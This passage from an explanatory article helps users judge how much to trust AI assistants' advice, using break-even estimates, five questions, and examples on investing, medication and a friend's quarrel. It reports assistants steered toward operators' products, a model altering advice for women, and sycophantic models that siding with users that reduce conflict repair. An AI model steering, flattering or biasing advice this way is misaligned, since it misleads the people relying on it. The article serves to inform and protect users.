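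If one adviser in ten steers, a user who takes the advice gains about 18 points on average, which she would give up by refusing all advice. The average gain falls to zero when about 45% of advisers steer, the break-even share given earlier. The researchers' adjustments for differences between the groups lower that share to about 42%.

The calculation assumes that honest and steered advice concern equally important decisions, but an operator has more to gain from steering important ones. The break-even share falls to about 29% if twice as much is at stake when advisers steer, and to about 7% if ten times as much is.

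It also assumes that, without advice, she would choose about as well as the average participant. Of those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose well without advice, so honest advice could raise that figure by at most 12.3 percentage points, while steered advice lowered it by 39.3. Their break-even share was therefore at most 24%. People who already know a subject should be more selective about advisers.

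Finally, the break-even calculation applies effects measured in a laboratory choice worth a few pence to decisions that matter far more. The break-even share is best read as a reason not to reject all advice just because some of it is steered. It doesn't make a 40% rate of steering acceptable, since the user would still do far worse than with honest advice.

A user may be able to correct for trusting an assistant too much or too little. Srinivasan and Thomason had their AI give reasons for its answer when a participant's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high, which reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. A user could similarly ask for the best case against advice she is about to accept, and for the reasons behind advice she is about to dismiss. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works when users request the arguments themselves, and a steered assistant might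 offer only weak objections.

### Five questions to ask first

A user can't put exact numbers into these formulas, but five questions help her estimate them.

- Who profits if she follows the advice? A commission makes bad advice more likely. She should find out who runs the assistant and what they sell, since the assistant may not tell her.
- Will she find out whether the advice was right? If she will find out soon, she can adjust. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people discounted a bad adviser only when they learned the correct answers. If she won't find out, any check has to come before she acts.
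- Can she reverse the decision? If so, she has less to lose, provided she sets a date to look at it again. People don't seem to take this into account on their own. Luettgau and colleagues rated the stakes of advice partly by how hard it would be to undo, and found no clear difference in how often people followed high-stakes and low-stakes advice.
- Is there an independent source? A good one has different sponsors and different information from the assistant, and doesn't depend on the user's own account. This determines both how much a check costs and how likely it is to work.
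- Has the advice leaned the same way before? If she knows which products pay a commission, she can notice a lean much sooner than she could notice bad results. Suppose an honest assistant would recommend such a product 20% of the time and a steered one 60%. If she starts with a 5% suspicion and sees three in a row, on unrelated purchases, her suspicion should rise to about 59%, because each one triples the odds. This is still not proof, since the sponsor's product is sometimes the best one.

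### A fund choice

Suppose a customer asks her bank's assistant where to invest for retirement. The bank profits from its own funds, and she won't learn for decades how well the advice worked. She can switch funds later, perhaps at some cost in taxes or fees, but may never think to. She can check the advice independently in a few minutes by comparing charges on a broker's list. With so much at stake, she should do this even if she trusts the bank.

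She has less reason to reject the rest of the advice. According to Vereckey, the assistants in the MIT study generally recommended saving more and spreading investments widely, and their advice improved when the prompt included full financial details. She could reasonably follow the general plan but check the specific fund.

A user's own history with an assistant can reveal some kinds of bias but not others. In the MIT simulations, the advice given in response to women's prompts led to about $50,000 less wealth at age 60 than the advice given in response to men's. Roughly two thirds of that gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest arose because the model changed its advice when the same prompt was labelled as a woman's. Some of that change may be justified, for instance by differences in life expectancy, but a woman who sees only her own answers can't know that it happened.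 She can ask again without mentioning her sex and see whether the advice changes.

### A medication question

Suppose she asks whether she can take an over-the-counter painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets. A general assistant may have no commercial interest in the answer, though a pharmacy's assistant might. She will soon know whether her headache is gone, but she may not notice a harmful interaction until much later, and stopping the painkiller won't undo a serious reaction.

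Someone thinking of combining medicines on an assistant's advice should first ask a pharmacist, who can answer in minutes, usually for free. They should list everything they take and ask what else they need to know, because the worst errors in medical advice from AI are often omissions. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* cites a poll in which about 42% of people who used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), one in five people who used AI for health said trouble affording or getting care was a major reason they used it.

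A model's high score on medical tests is not a good reason to skip consulting a pharmacist. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading models to identify a medical problem and decide what to do about it. They did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people who used their usual resources.

Relying too little on an assistant's advice can also be dangerous. If an assistant tells a user that a symptom needs urgent care, she should act on that advice without waiting for a second opinion, because a false alarm may take up an afternoon but ignoring a correct warning could kill her. If the assistant tells her not to worry about the same symptom, she should check that advice before relying on it.

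### A quarrel with a friend

When a user asks an assistant about a quarrel with a friend, probably no sponsor profits from the answer, but the operator may benefit if she feels supported and comes back. She will never see how the friendship would have gone with different advice. Waiting to send an angry message does little harm, but she can't take it back once her friend has read it.

Any bias in the advice most likely favors her own side. Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic model reduced people's willingness to repair a conflict by 28% in a study with imagined conversations and by 10% in one with live chats. An exploratory analysis suggests this was partly because the sycophantic model less often prompted people to consider the other person's view. She shouldn't assume that only lonely or trusting people are affected, because *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful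 and less satisfying* found no sign that the effects it measured were concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI.

She can test for this bias by opening a new conversation and describing the quarrel as her friend would. If the assistant again sides with whoever is asking, its verdict is no evidence of who was right. The assistant may still help her write a calmer message or think of explanations she had missed. A second assistant would be a poor independent source because it would get the same one-sided account. Her friend knows the other side, and asking how she saw the argument is usually a small, reversible step.
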